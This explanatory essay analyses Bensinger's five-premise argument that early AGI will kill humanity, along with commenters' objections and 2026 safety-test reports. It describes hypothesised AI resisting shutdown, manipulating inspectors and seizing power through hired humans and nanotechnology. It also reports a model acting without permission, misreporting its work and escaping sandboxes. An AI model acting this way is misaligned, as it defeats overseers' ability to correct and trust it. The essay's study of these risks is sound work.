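# Rob Bensinger's "An Artificially Structured Argument for Expecting AGI Ruin"

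## What was Bensinger asked for, and what argument did he give?

*An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* is an essay that Rob Bensinger published on 7 May 2023 on LessWrong, a web forum whose members have argued about the dangers of advanced AI since 2009. It argues from five premises, supported by a long annotated reading list, that the first AI systems able to reason about science roughly as well as people do will very likely kill everyone. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. Bensinger uses "general intelligence" to mean whatever lets human brains do astrophysics and category theory (an abstract branch of mathematics), although evolution never selected brains for either.

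Bensinger worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded in 2000. MIRI worked on alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or humanity intend. Its researchers were known for doubting that anyone would do this in time. In a footnote, Bensinger wrote that readers could treat the essay as his own attempt, and that he had released it without waiting for colleagues to endorse it or ask for changes. Yudkowsky and the others might not agree with all of it.

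### A philosopher's request

In April 2023 David Chalmers, a philosopher at New York University best known for his work on consciousness, asked on Twitter whether "the argument for AGI ruin" had a canonical source, preferably one that set it out with premises and a conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz (2023) quoted the tweet on 20 April in *AI #8: People Can Do Reasonable Things*, an issue of his weekly newsletter. In a 2010 publication, Chalmers had defended the idea that machines able to design better machines could soon leave human intelligence far behind.

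Mowshowitz traced many of the discussions around it to a tweet by Yudkowsky, who had written that the case for ruin never depends on "some weird special pathway". Yudkowsky thinks that ordinary paths lead to ruin and that the supposed ways to avoid it are the special ones. Chalmers wanted to know what this claim rests on. His exchange with Yudkowsky did not satisfy him, because he could see plenty of relevant considerations "but no clear central chain of reasoning". The quotation comes from Jonathan Erhardt's *Formulating the AI Doom Argument for Analytic Philosophers* (2023). Erhardt thought the two men had partly talked past each other, and he offered his own formulation.

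Bensinger first answered, also on Twitter, that no such chain exists. He said that people who expect ruin had raised their estimate of the danger as they looked at many separate lines of evidence, rather than deducing it. The observations that weighed most, he said, differ from person to person and are hard to put into words. Chalmers replied that he would happily settle for a complex probabilistic argument, though he worried about how much the weights would vary. Mowshowitz understood the difficulties but called them "excuses". He wrote that with stakes like these, somebody had to produce a canonical explanation at every level of complexity.

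The essay opens by repeating the Twitter answer almost word for word, and this is why Bensinger called its structure artificial. He offered a "pseudo-deductive argument" to organise discussion, so that readers who disagree can point to the premise they doubt. This is a fair device, but it has a drawback for anyone who wants to test his view. Refuting a premise defeats the written argument but may leave the evidence that persuaded Bensinger largely unaffected. Chalmers had said he would settle for probabilities on the premises, but the essay gives none.

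Chalmers had also asked for "canonical (or at least MIRI-canonical)" cases for the premises, especially the first, second and fifth. Bensinger therefore included a reading list, which draws heavily on Yudkowsky's writings and also on Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He acknowledged gaps in it. He knew of no good resource that fully captured MIRI's thinking on why advanced systems would behave as though they had goals. He wrote that MIRI had never produced a canonical case for expecting such systems to be very powerful, and he did not think it had written a centralised argument for the fifth premise either. He explained this last omission by saying that MIRI was more interested in changing the situation than in describing it.

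### The five premises

Bensinger's argument is about what he called STEM-level AGI (from "science, technology, engineering and mathematics"), meaning AGI with "the basic mental machinery" to reason about all the hard sciences roughly as well as humans do. Such a system might still not have learned any physics, just as many clever people haven't. He introduced the term because some definitions of AGI already included OpenAI's GPT-4, then two months old, which was not what he had in mind. Readers immediately disagreed about how capable a system must be to qualify.

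Bensinger defines the *invention* of STEM-level AGI as the first moment a developer correctly recognises that it can build a working system within a year, so invention can come up to a year before any such system exists. *Early* STEM-level AGI is whatever STEM-level AGI developers build in the five years after that moment.

The premises, under Bensinger's own names for them, are these:

1. *Substantial Difficulty of Averting Instrumental Pressures.* Suppose a STEM-level AGI understands its situation and does not value human survival for its own sake. As a strong default, and without alignment breakthroughs, it will want to kill all humans if it can.
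2. *Substantial Difficulty of Value Loading.* As a strong default, again without alignment breakthroughs, STEM-level AGIs will not value human survival for its own sake. ("Value loading" means causing a system to hold certain values. Getting it to understand them is a different and much easier job.)
3. *High Early Capabilities.* As a strong default, developers will scale early STEM-level AGIs up to the point where the systems understand their situation and could kill all humans if they wanted to. A breakthrough in alignment or in global coordination could prevent this.
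4. *Conditional Ruin.* Suppose it is very likely that neither kind of breakthrough will arrive before the invention of STEM-level AGI. Then, given the first three premises, early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill everyone.
5. *Inadequacy.* It is in fact very likely that neither kind of breakthrough will arrive by then.

From these Bensinger concluded that early STEM-level AGI will very likely kill all humans.

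Bensinger argues that the AI will not care whether people live, so it will have reason to remove them, and that it will be strong enough to do it. Each of those steps has the same exception, "unless there is a breakthrough", which Inadequacy is meant to rule out. Conditional Ruin then moves from three strong defaults to one "very likely". Whether the three defaults justify that conclusion is a question about the logic of the argument more than about AI.

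Bensinger used "strong default" to mean what will happen unless something unusual prevents it, but he did not assign it a probability. He also did not say how large an advance must be to count as a breakthrough, so readers could disagree about whether one has already happened.

The "instrumental pressures" in the first premise come from what Bostrom called instrumental convergence in *Superintelligence*, the idea that agents with very different final goals will seek similar means. Whatever its goal, an agent will usually do better if it continues to exist and has more power and resources. Bensinger pointed out that this is too weak for his argument, since many creatures seek resources without exterminating anyone. He needed a stronger claim, which he called catastrophic instrumental convergence, that most goals favour killing all humans whenever there is an easy and reliable way to do it.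 The machine would have reason to do so even without hating people, because they could threaten its plans and because they use, and consist of, materials that could serve other ends. A system could want this for years without acting on it if no such way was available.

A pivotal act is a use of powerful AI that stops other AI systems from destroying the world. The term appears in none of the five premises but comes up throughout Bensinger's discussion of them. If the technology is going to spread, a careful developer gains little by keeping only its own system harmless, because somebody less careful will soon have one too. If it makes sense to build such a system at all, the obvious move is to use it to stop the others. Bensinger noted a simpler argument for pivotal acts, which is that if everyone had the power to destroy the world, someone would do it on purpose. He thought the real situation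 was far worse, because these systems would be dangerous even in the hands of well-meaning people. The same danger makes a pivotal act difficult, since it requires a very capable system that does what its operators want.

### Why five years

Bensinger thought that once someone invents STEM-level AGI, humanity will very probably destroy itself in less than five years, and perhaps in as little as three months or a year. He attributed much of the technical and political difficulty to this speed. Engineers usually make a new technology safe by learning from mistakes, which takes time and requires that the mistakes be survivable. With decades to work on such systems before a catastrophe, researchers could try an approach, watch it fail and try another, while governments built support for a policy and then carried it out. They could do little of this in a few months.

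He also expected rival developers to catch up with the first one within months or a few years, leaving a cautious leader even less time. In a footnote, he considered a developer who relies on a pivotal act but leaves the wider world unmonitored after AGI is invented. He wrote that one year of this already meant "taking on a lot of risk" and that three years was clearly too long.

The same footnote describes an exception. If engineers had by then achieved whole-brain emulation, a working copy of a human brain in a computer, and could run copies of safety-minded researchers a thousand times faster than ordinary thought, five calendar years would hold five thousand years of thinking. Bensinger supposed that monitoring everyone else would then become fairly trivial. He considered achieving emulation in the first place the hard part. The example shows that he believed people were short of working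 time to understand the machines before the machines could do irreversible harm.

The five-year figure is a working definition that Bensinger did not derive from anything. He added that the situation could be dire even if no AI system gained control of the world within five years. Someone who expects the catastrophe twenty years after invention would reject his conclusion as written but share most of his alarm.

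### Why he argued about survival

Bensinger cared most about the claim that these systems very likely will not value good outcomes of any kind, so that if humanity went extinct, nothing else of much worth would take its place. This mattered more to him than extinction itself. He expected something like a process that turned the planet into equipment, with nobody there to enjoy it, rather than a future that belonged to flourishing, thoughtful machines.

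Bensinger also had doubts about the phrase "human survival". He considers himself a transhumanist, meaning that he welcomes the use of technology to change human nature. He thinks it is bad for people to die against their will, but probably good for them to choose to move their minds into computers and develop into something new, which might technically count as extinction.

He used the phrase anyway because he imagined that Chalmers wanted an argument whose importance a wide range of people would see at once. People don't need to settle what a good far future looks like to see that it would be bad for AI to kill them and their families. More abstract language could also mislead readers into thinking he meant something milder, because they might expect someone with such a frightening idea in mind to say so directly. He meant the phrase literally, and wrote that if he were mostly worried about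 disasters that leave people alive, he would discuss those.

The choice affects what counts as an objection. Evidence that a powerful AI might keep some people alive, because it cared slightly about them or found them useful, would weaken the case for the conclusion Bensinger wrote down. It would do much less to ease his larger fear, since a small protected population could survive while nearly everything else was lost.

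### The earlier version

Bensinger had made much of this case weeks earlier in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, written in April 2023, which gives ten reasons for worry and doesn't try to arrange them as a proof. Until then he had been sending people to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which he found rather long and more concerned with specific open technical problems than with the basics. He described his own list as a summary of what worried him, and he did not expect it to make a newcomer as confident as he was.

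Most of the ten reasons reappear in some form among the five premises. Bensinger began by claiming that general scientific ability is enormously powerful and that machines will overtake people at it immediately or very quickly. He argued that human brains are far from the limit of what is possible, since they can barely multiply two modest numbers without paper. This became High Early Capabilities. Value Loading draws on his points that human decency depends on a lot of complicated machinery in the brain, which a machine does not acquire by being good at imitating people, and that current methods let developers shape a system's behaviour without designing the mechanisms that produce it. Nobody can train a system not to kill people by showing it real examples of itself doing so. Inadequacy draws on his remarks that alignment research had barely advanced in ten years and that neither the AI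 field nor the wider world was taking the danger seriously.

Other parts of the list don't have their own premise in the argument. One is Bensinger's general pessimism about software, on the grounds that complex programs go wrong in ways their developers did not foresee and that secure versions have almost always lagged far behind insecure ones. Another is his guess about how soon STEM-level AGI would arrive. He wrote that it was probably not 50 or 150 years away and could well be 5 or 15, and that he would be "outright optimistic" if he learned it was 200 years away.

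Bensinger said his ten earlier reasons need not all be true for the danger to be high, so a reader who rejects one can lower their estimate a little. The later essay's five-step argument, a form Chalmers had asked for, needs every premise, which makes it look as if ruin would be averted if any one of them were false. Bensinger's own reasoning does not have this structure. In April he had maintained that many paths lead to disaster and few lead away from it, though he did not treat this as decisive, observing that rocket launches also need many things to go right together and NASA mostly succeeds.

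The other change concerns goals. In the April list, Bensinger had said that the danger comes from plans, and called it a misconception that it comes from something murky about "agents" or self-awareness. He used "plan" to mean any sequence of actions that pushes the world into a state that is hard to reach. He imagined drawing a plan at random from all the plans anyone could write down, weighted by length, knowing only that it would succeed in inventing fast whole-brain emulation. He argued that carrying it out would almost certainly kill everyone, because a plan that can achieve something so difficult must involve gaining a lot of knowledge and power, and is more likely to work if it also includes gathering resources and removing whatever might interfere. In this thought experiment, the harm comes from the difficulty of the task, even though nobody wants anything.

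In the May essay, Bensinger brought goals back into the argument, mainly because he thought Chalmers's intended readers were quite different from his own. He defined the word as minimally as he could, saying that a system has goals if it selects outputs that competently steer the world toward particular states, whether or not anything inside it resembles human volition. Readers of *Superintelligence* would find this familiar. Bringing goals back also meant Bensinger had to defend a claim he had been able to skip in April, that a machine good enough at science will steer toward outcomes at all.

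## Why would such a system want to kill people, and could its makers prevent that?

Bensinger splits his first premise into three sub-claims. STEM-level AGIs will by default behave as though they have goals (1a). Most goals give a system reason to kill all humans whenever it can do so easily and reliably (1b). Even very careful developers will fail to remove the pressure to kill humans from a system powerful enough to perform a pivotal act (1c). He splits the second premise into four more sub-claims, because developers who can't restrain a system might still hope to give it decent values.

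### What counts as having goals

In *An Artificially Structured Argument for Expecting AGI Ruin*, Bensinger counts a system as having goals even if it isn't conscious, has no model of itself, and contains no component that an engineer could identify as the goal. The system can have several goals, its goals can change over time, and its parts can push toward different outcomes. A group of systems can also have a goal that no single system in it has. Even a goal that concerns only the system's own mind counts, because a machine that wants its mind in a certain state has to care about its hardware, and therefore about anything that might affect the hardware.

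Restricting the system to text doesn't remove its goals, and neither does having people do the physical work on its instructions. In that case, Bensinger writes, "the humans are the actuators from the AI's perspective". The only behaviour he doesn't count as goal-directed is like that of the sphex, a wasp known for repeating a fixed routine regardless of the result. He adds that small enough parts of any brain look like this, so he judges a system by whether its parts together steer towards an outcome.

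Bensinger gives several reasons to expect steering. It is a simple idea with a simple formal structure, and departures from it tend to be wasteful. For example, an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a small fee for each swap and end up where it began, so training or self-revision will tend to remove such circular preferences. He also cites the writer Gwern Branwen, who argued that systems that act will outcompete systems that only advise.

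His main reason is that doing science requires strategic thinking. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, he had argued that research takes "laserlike focus" because a thinker has to pick the few useful questions out of an enormous number of useless ones. A system that does this is already steering its own thoughts toward a result, and Bensinger thinks it would be hard to keep it strategic about those thoughts but passive about the outside world.

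He also appeals to evolution, which selected brains for tasks like avoiding poisonous berries and winning allies, and produced goal-directed creatures that later proved able to do science. This precedent is weaker than it looks, because animals had to act in the world to survive long before any of them did science. Their goals may have come from that need rather than from anything science requires.

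Bensinger admitted that he knew of no good resource for 1a. In a reply that went unanswered, a commenter said he didn't know of one either and added, "I continue to regard it as the missing step."

Bensinger did reply to other objections. One commenter suggested that novelty-seeking is directed behaviour that doesn't aim at any particular state of the world. Bensinger answered that a system that arranges the world to get more new experiences is steering, so the usual worries apply to it, but a system that merely picks whichever action least resembles its earlier ones, regardless of the consequences, is not. He also replied to a complaint that no machine can represent a detailed state of the world, saying that a goal needs only a criterion. A machine could have the goal of making the number of promethium atoms near the centre of the galaxy odd without modelling the galaxy.

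The harder case is a system that answers a question and then stops. A commenter pointed out that such a system must be simple, since it already existed. A reply cited AutoGPT, a 2023 program that ran GPT-4 in a loop so that it could set itself tasks, as a sign of how easily people turn such a system into one that keeps working. The commenter answered that the extra step still makes the result less simple. That is a fair objection to the argument from simplicity, but it barely weakens the argument from incentives, because people who want work done will take the extra step.

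Bensinger also considers giving a passive machine no output and reading its scientific discoveries from its internals. He grants that this could work for people who understood those internals thoroughly. If they understood them only partially, he thinks the system could learn what its inspectors look at and use the inspection as another way to influence them.

### From goals to killing

Bensinger gets from 1a to 1b through instrumental convergence, the idea that survival, power and resources help a system whatever its goal is, and people can get in the way. The system also has a reason to keep its goal from changing, because a later version with a different goal would stop working toward the current one. Bensinger's sources add that agents of similar strength have reasons to trade and compromise, but a much stronger agent can take what it wants. They also argue that humans are unlikely to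 be the best tools for most purposes that aren't human ones.

A commenter doubted that 1b follows from 1a, for reasons that involve decision theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences over gambles meet certain conditions acts as though it were maximising the expected value of some utility function *u*. It prefers gamble A to gamble B exactly when E[*u*(A)] > E[*u*(B)]. One condition is transitivity, which rules out the loops described above. Another is completeness, which means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.

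The commenter argued that 1a doesn't by itself imply completeness or transitivity. Suppose an agent prefers £11 to £10, but has no preference between either sum and a holiday. It can't be indifferent between £10 and the holiday, because then it would have to prefer £11 to the holiday. No single scale of value can represent this agent's preferences. The agent doesn't necessarily need such a scale to avoid losing money, because it can refuse anything worse than an option it has already given up.

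The commenter conceded that such a system might still be frightening, since it could firmly prefer an outcome that people would hate. But the commenter argued that nobody could then predict that it would push very hard in any one direction, and the case for lethality depends on that prediction. This objection also drew no reply. It seriously weakens the argument, because 1b requires more than 1a does. In 1a, Bensinger defined goals so loosely that almost any competent system has them, including one with several goals that drift. For 1b, he needs goals that would give the system enough reason not to leave eight billion people alone.

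Another commenter called the premise overstated, arguing that an unaligned AI would by default be indifferent to human survival and would want people gone only if it were confident it could replace everything they do to keep it running. Bensinger accepts the indifference, since the AI in his argument kills people for their resources or because they might interfere. His claim 1b applies only where killing people is easy and reliable, which it would not be for an AI that needs them to run its power stations. The objection therefore mostly concerns how capable early systems will be. The only reply to the comment addressed a side remark about evolution rather than the main point.

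### Why careful developers would fail too

If 1a and 1b are true, the least informed and least careful developers will build systems that would kill everyone given the chance. Claim 1c is that, by default, even developers careful enough to attempt a pivotal act won't be able to remove the dangerous pressures from a system strong enough to carry it out.

The makers would want the system to be corrigible, meaning that it lets its operators shut it down, correct it and inspect it without resisting or manipulating them. But having a goal gives a system a reason to resist. For example, a machine whose task is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't fetch coffee once it is off. MIRI researchers worked for some time on roughly the simplest version of the problem, a button that switches a system from one utility function to another, and did not solve it.

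Suppose a system scores outcomes by a function *U* while its shutdown button is untouched and by *S* once someone presses it. If it expects a higher score with the button untouched, it has a reason to keep people away from the button. If it expects a higher score after a press, it has a reason to get them to press it. Designers can adjust *S* until the two expected scores match, but then the system has no reason to keep the button working or to build one into any successor it creates.

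Some researchers, most prominently the computer scientist Stuart Russell, hope that a machine unsure what people want would let them correct it, because it could learn from their corrections. MIRI argues that the machine would have no reason to defer once it had learned all it could from people. If it had been learning toward the wrong target, they could no longer fix it.

The commenter who had raised novelty-seeking argued that a clever system would know its stated goal was only a rough version of what its creator meant. Bensinger replied that evolution created humans, who do not adopt evolution's "goal" as their own. In the last reply, the commenter objected that evolution is not an agent and intends nothing, and that people who believe in a creator with intentions do wonder what those were.

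Bensinger considers two other approaches. Developers could train a system to stop thinking whenever its thoughts approach a dangerous topic, but nobody knows how to specify which topics are dangerous, and they are hard to separate from harmless ones in complex real-world problems. Developers could also limit how hard the system tries. But a system that tries only mildly may still build, or turn itself into, one that tries hard, so developers would have to make it want to stay mild. That requires giving it the right values, which is the subject of his second premise.

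### Giving it values instead

The four sub-claims of this premise move from the most ambitious goal to more modest ones. Bensinger claims that AI systems will not share human values if nobody makes an effort to instill them (2a), and he considers it nearly impossible to instill all of those values in the first STEM-level AGIs (2b). Developers could settle for enough human morality to prevent disaster, but he expects that to fail by default (2c). As a last resort, they could build a system that safely wants to carry out one assigned task, the pivotal act, which would give them time to work on the rest. He expects this to fail by default too (2d).

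Bensinger writes that 2b motivates "1d", but his list has no 1d, and he appears to mean 2d. Careful developers would need a pivotal act even if 1c were false, because making their own system safe would not stop careless developers.

The case for 2a is that intelligence does not determine what a mind cares about. Capable minds should all come to accept valid logical arguments, since logic helps with nearly any goal, but caring about humans helps with far fewer. Bensinger also gives reasons to think that humans became kind partly by luck. Early humans depended on people besides their relatives, could not calculate what each kindness would gain them, and became powerful before natural selection could narrow their concern again. Training a neural network reproduces few of these conditions.

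Bensinger adds that the space of possible minds is enormous. This shows only that a system won't have good values automatically, not that its makers can't build them in. Most possible computer programs crash, yet programmers write ones that run. The argument therefore depends more on the case for 2b. Human values have many parts, and losing just one might ruin nearly everything. It isn't clear which values count as "core", or how to install them without making today's moral mistakes permanent. Bensinger doesn't think the difficulty is getting a machine to understand human values, because even one that wanted only paperclips would study what people want.

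2c matters most in practice, since developers don't need a saint. Bensinger's sources rely here on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking what it stands for once someone optimises it. It comes in four varieties:

- *Regressional*: picking the highest score also picks the luckiest errors in the measurement.
- *Extremal*: a link that holds in ordinary conditions breaks at the extremes.
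- *Causal*: pushing on something that merely accompanies the goal does not move the goal.
- *Adversarial*: another agent exploits the measure.

All four problems get worse as the optimiser gets stronger, so an instruction such as "don't have too large an impact" could be adequate for a weak system but disastrous for a strong one.

One commenter reported training GPT-2-medium, a small language model, on 549 stories explaining a shutdown phrase, "activate Oath", and called the result "full value loading". The model learned to respond to the phrase, but it had no power to resist. The experiment did not show whether a system with reasons to stay on would keep responding.

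2d depends heavily on what the task is. MIRI had published no detailed account of pivotal acts, but Bensinger compares the abilities they require to those needed to place two strawberries, identical cell by cell but not molecule by molecule, on a plate. He knew of no act weak enough to be clearly safe and strong enough to save the world. In a footnote, he says he would consider a system more likely to be safe if it had no internal representation of humans, which fits his general view that safety need not come from benevolence. He also says the arguments for 2d overlap heavily with those for 2b and 2c, so they don't count as separate evidence.

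### Yudkowsky's answer to Chalmers

Yudkowsky replied to Chalmers himself, in a long post on Twitter about why alignment is so hard. He made five points, which cover much the same ground:

1. Alignment has to carry over from a system too weak to be dangerous to one that is dangerous. Nobody can correct a superintelligence that objects to the correction, and nobody gets a hundred tries at a pivotal act, grading each one afterwards. This supports 2c and 2d.
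2. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a neural network to score better in training, will not aim its goals precisely enough to hold in new conditions. Natural selection favoured reproduction and produced drives that only went along with it in ancestral surroundings. This supports 2c as well.
3. Human values are hard to encode, even in a system that already knows a lot about people. Yudkowsky suggests that even 100 bits of information would be a lot without precise targeting. That is like picking one possibility out of about 10³⁰. This is the case for 2b.
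4. Corrigibility does not fit naturally into any coherent account of a goal-directed system, as MIRI's failed work on the button illustrates. This is 1c.
5. Put together, these mean that something will go wrong when developers try to build a system that is useful enough and also restricted to one task. The result will point in the wrong direction and won't defer to people who try to fix it. This is 2d, with 1c behind it.

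Under the fifth point, Yudkowsky imagines developers adjusting a system until the warning signs stop. "When you optimize against visible failure, you optimize against visibility," he writes. He compares this to a country that refuses to appoint visibly evil dictators and gets an invisibly evil one. He does not claim that alignment would be impossible given decades of work and unlimited chances to learn from mistakes. The argument therefore depends a good deal on whether early failures will be small enough to learn from and informative about later ones.

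### What recent alignment tests add

By 2026 developers had systems that worked on their own for long stretches, and tests of how those systems behaved. In September OpenAI scrapped the release of one model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Zeff's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Wall Street Journal, 2026) reported that it was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and more prone to press ahead without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) says it had become more persistent.

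This gives some support to 1a, because OpenAI wanted persistence and got a model that also treated its users' permission as optional. It also supports 2c, since a more capable model was less well aligned than its predecessor. But it falls far short of showing 1b, because overstepping an assignment to finish it doesn't show that a system wants anything beyond the assignment. Testing also caught the problem before release.

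Anthropic's results that autumn were more encouraging. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported that in controlled tests Claude Mythos 5.2 was less likely to break out of a sandbox, an environment that isolates a program from everything else.

Lower capability can't explain the improvement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. Developers evidently can make a specific kind of misconduct rarer while capability rises, which counts against the most pessimistic reading of 2c. But the misconduct may still be too common. A system that gave in to 3% of its temptations would have about an 80% chance of giving in at least once over fifty independent temptations, and Bensinger's argument concerns systems for which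 a single lapse could be impossible to recover from.

Another limit of controlled tests is that a capable model might recognise them. If a model behaves well when it suspects it is being tested, the test can't establish whether it would behave as well elsewhere.

Bensinger's sources predicted good results like these, expecting AI systems to score better and better on measures of alignment before becoming dangerous. They thought this would create a false sense of security, since some problems appear only at higher levels of intelligence and others return after an early fix. This may be right, but it also weakens some of the evidence for his side. If good behaviour in today's models is weak evidence about far more capable ones, so is bad behaviour, and GPT-6.1 Astra's lapses may be faults that better training will remove.

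The motive in 1b is especially hard to test for because it is conditional. A system that would kill everyone if it found an easy and reliable way has no reason to act differently from a harmless one until it finds such a way, and no laboratory test can give it a real opportunity to kill everyone. Researchers would have to find the motive by reading the system's internals, which Bensinger's sources consider extremely difficult to do well enough.

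## Would early systems be powerful enough to kill everyone?

A system that would kill everyone if it could still needs enough power to do it. Bensinger's third premise, High Early Capabilities, is that developers will give STEM-level systems that much power within a few years of inventing them. How much more capable developers would have to make these systems depends on how capable they are at first, and Bensinger's definition of "STEM-level" left some readers unsure about that.

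### Which scientist is the standard?

A commenter on the Alignment Forum asked whether Bensinger's "human-level" reasoning meant that of someone at the 50th percentile, someone at the 99.999th, or all of humanity combined. The commenter also asked whether the system must be able to run experiments. A reader on LessWrong called the term "STEM-level" a "type error", because STEM is a subject, not a level.

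Bensinger replied with a more concrete test, which is that a STEM-level AGI must be at least as productive as a scientist who makes varied, original contributions to a hard science that requires understanding the physical world. It can apply theories to real phenomena, design new technology and physical experiments, operate equipment, and think of new ideas that turn out to be true and important. It has to be "fully doing science", though not necessarily well enough to win a Nobel Prize. He tentatively set the standard at the top 5% of Americans with STEM doctorates. People with those doctorates might be the top 1% of Americans in scientific ability, which would put the standard at about one American in 2,000.

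Bensinger could not say what the "basic mental machinery" in his definition consists of. He thought GPT-4 lacked some of it, but called this a "gestalt impression" from comparing its output with that of top scientists. He was also mostly happy to count an AI as STEM-level if it would build a superintelligence given enough time, data and infrastructure. Top human scientists would pass this test, but a million chimpanzees with billions of years probably never would, unless they evolved into something else. The test is looser than his definition, since a system could pass it slowly, and perhaps without being much good at chemistry.

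The commenter on the Alignment Forum also pointed out that if humans are STEM-level, they should already be able to perform pivotal acts. Bensinger conceded that the weakest STEM-level AGIs couldn't perform one either, but he expects developers to move quickly from those to far more powerful systems. A system that has only just crossed his threshold may therefore be no more able to kill everyone than a good physicist is, and the premise depends mostly on what developers do in the few years after that.

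### How close AI had come by late 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how much the company's coding agents, models that do programming tasks by themselves, were speeding up its research. In October, the agents finished without human help an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. These figures come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), which also gives success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and only 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that some researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of agents a day, and that OpenAI still considered people central to the work.

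The results are most relevant to Bensinger's chimpanzee test, because a system would build a superintelligence by doing AI research. An agent that fails most half-day tasks is not yet a productive researcher. But its success rate at least doubled in seven months, and a system can make the people around it much faster without finishing every task alone. The figures provide little evidence about whether it could do science outside a computer.

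Biology is closer to what Bensinger had in mind. Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) describes a dispute over Anthropic's announcement that AI agents at its biology lab had found an unusual pattern in viral DNA. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), about 950 copies of Anthropic's model Claude spent 21 hours searching a DNA database. They collected over 200,000 reverse transcriptases (enzymes that copy RNA into DNA), narrowed these to 3,500 candidate systems, and wrote reports on 20. One system had a long row of evenly spaced repeats, arranged somewhat like part of CRISPR, the gene-editing tool.

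Human scientists then tested it in the laboratory. They found that the repeats become active when a virus infects a bacterium, but did not discover what the repeats do. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had kept drafts of his University of Copenhagen dissertation in a private Claude account, said that his unpublished work contained "essentially the same finding". He did not accuse Anthropic of taking it deliberately, and thought it more plausible that people had guided the search more than the company implied. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin said such systems were good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field", and pointed out that four of the paper's six authors were senior molecular biologists.

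Even if Anthropic's account is entirely accurate, this falls short of Bensinger's test. The agents judged for themselves which patterns were interesting, which is part of doing science and something GPT-4 could hardly do. But people carried out the experiments, and one discovery whose function is unknown isn't a varied record of original contributions.

AI's most striking results have been in mathematics, but a system could solve every open problem there without meeting Bensinger's standard. He chose the hard sciences because he wanted to pick out reasoning about the physical world. A mathematician can check a proof by reasoning alone, and a computer can often do so in minutes, but a chemist has to test a new theory by experiment, using instruments that may be faulty and samples that may be impure. In a footnote, Bensinger mentions an unfinished draft in which Yudkowsky claimed that even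 a very powerful theorem-prover wouldn't help save the world. It doesn't quite follow that one couldn't help destroy it, since Bensinger thinks seizing power is somewhat easier than a pivotal act. Mathematical skill also carries over to theoretical physics, as Claude's work on black holes suggests. Success in mathematics is good evidence that machines can reason deeply, but much weaker evidence that they could build a weapon.

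### Is thinking the hard part?

Bensinger divides the premise into three claims. The first is that some early developers will be able to build systems that understand their situation and could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority over everyone else to take control of the world (3a). The second is that many other developers will soon be able to build such systems too (3b), and the third is that some of them will do so (3c).

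*An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* supports 3a largely with comments by Nate Soares, a colleague of Bensinger's at MIRI. Soares thinks the obstacle to gaining such an advantage is very likely a lack of cognition "of a deep and high-quality variety". His example is nanotechnology, machines built with molecular precision. Living cells contain ribosomes, which read RNA and assemble the proteins it specifies. A mind that thoroughly understood how proteins fold could design working machines made of protein and have ribosomes build them. It wouldn't need a body or a factory, because anyone with an internet connection can acquire money anonymously and hire strangers to do physical jobs, including making RNA.

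Soares adds that ability probably doesn't grow smoothly with understanding. Someone who has worked out only 90% of how a nanomachine will behave gets a machine that doesn't work, not one that is 90% as useful. He would rather have 100,000 hours from trained software engineers than a million hours from six-year-olds. If he is right, a series of systems could look harmless until one understands just enough more than its predecessor to be dangerous.

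Bensinger thinks people could build nanotechnology without AGI, given enough time. In the comments, he quoted an unpublished 2017 draft in which he and another MIRI researcher guessed how long it would take if AI algorithms did not improve. They meant technology about as capable as biology, and advanced enough to have given a group in 2017 a decisive advantage.

| Project | Time allowed | Chance of success |
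|---|---|---|
| Fifty copies of the mathematician John von Neumann in five teams, with plenty of lab technicians | 25 years | 50% |
| $10 billion and a leader who can attract top researchers | 10 years | 15% |
| The same $10 billion project | 25 years | 40% |
| The same kind of project with $20 billion | 50 years | 85% |

The draft describes such predictions as "rough and intuitive", and Bensinger criticized them more harshly, but they still help to show what 3a requires. Suppose the von Neumann project takes 25 years, and a machine can do the thinking a thousand times faster but can't speed up the laboratory work. If *f* is the share of the time spent on laboratory work, the machine takes 25 × (*f* + (1 − *f*)/1000) years. That is about two and a half years if *f* is one tenth, and about twelve and a half if *f* is one half. The machine can finish within Bensinger's five-year window only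 if laboratory work makes up less than about a fifth of the original 25 years.

The draft gives no such share, but it does list the obstacles: fitting the pieces of the puzzle together, doing some difficult computations, and making basic tools with which to make better tools. Making tools sounds like lab work, which seems to conflict with Soares's view that building the machines very likely requires only cognition. A clever system could shorten the lab work by choosing better experiments and running many at once, but nobody knows by how much.

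### Trial and error

Several LessWrong readers objected on this point. One wrote that anybody who works in technology knows how much iteration it takes to make something work in the real world, and found it implausible that an AGI could skip this. The same reader complained that the premise conflates understanding one's situation with the very different ability to kill all humans. This distinction is useful because a system could acquire the first ability years before the second, and during those years researchers could study a system that had a motive to kill humans but was not yet able to.

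The reader also doubted that an AGI could be much better at taking over the world's resources than evolution, after its billions of years of trial and error with self-replicating systems. Another commenter answered that humans managed it in a few thousand years, spreading into environments their bodies were badly suited to, and then over a few centuries tapped resources that no organism had used before. The commenter added that computers are several orders of magnitude faster than brains. This reply answers the comparison to evolution well but barely addresses the point about iteration, because humans experimented a great deal in those thousands of years.

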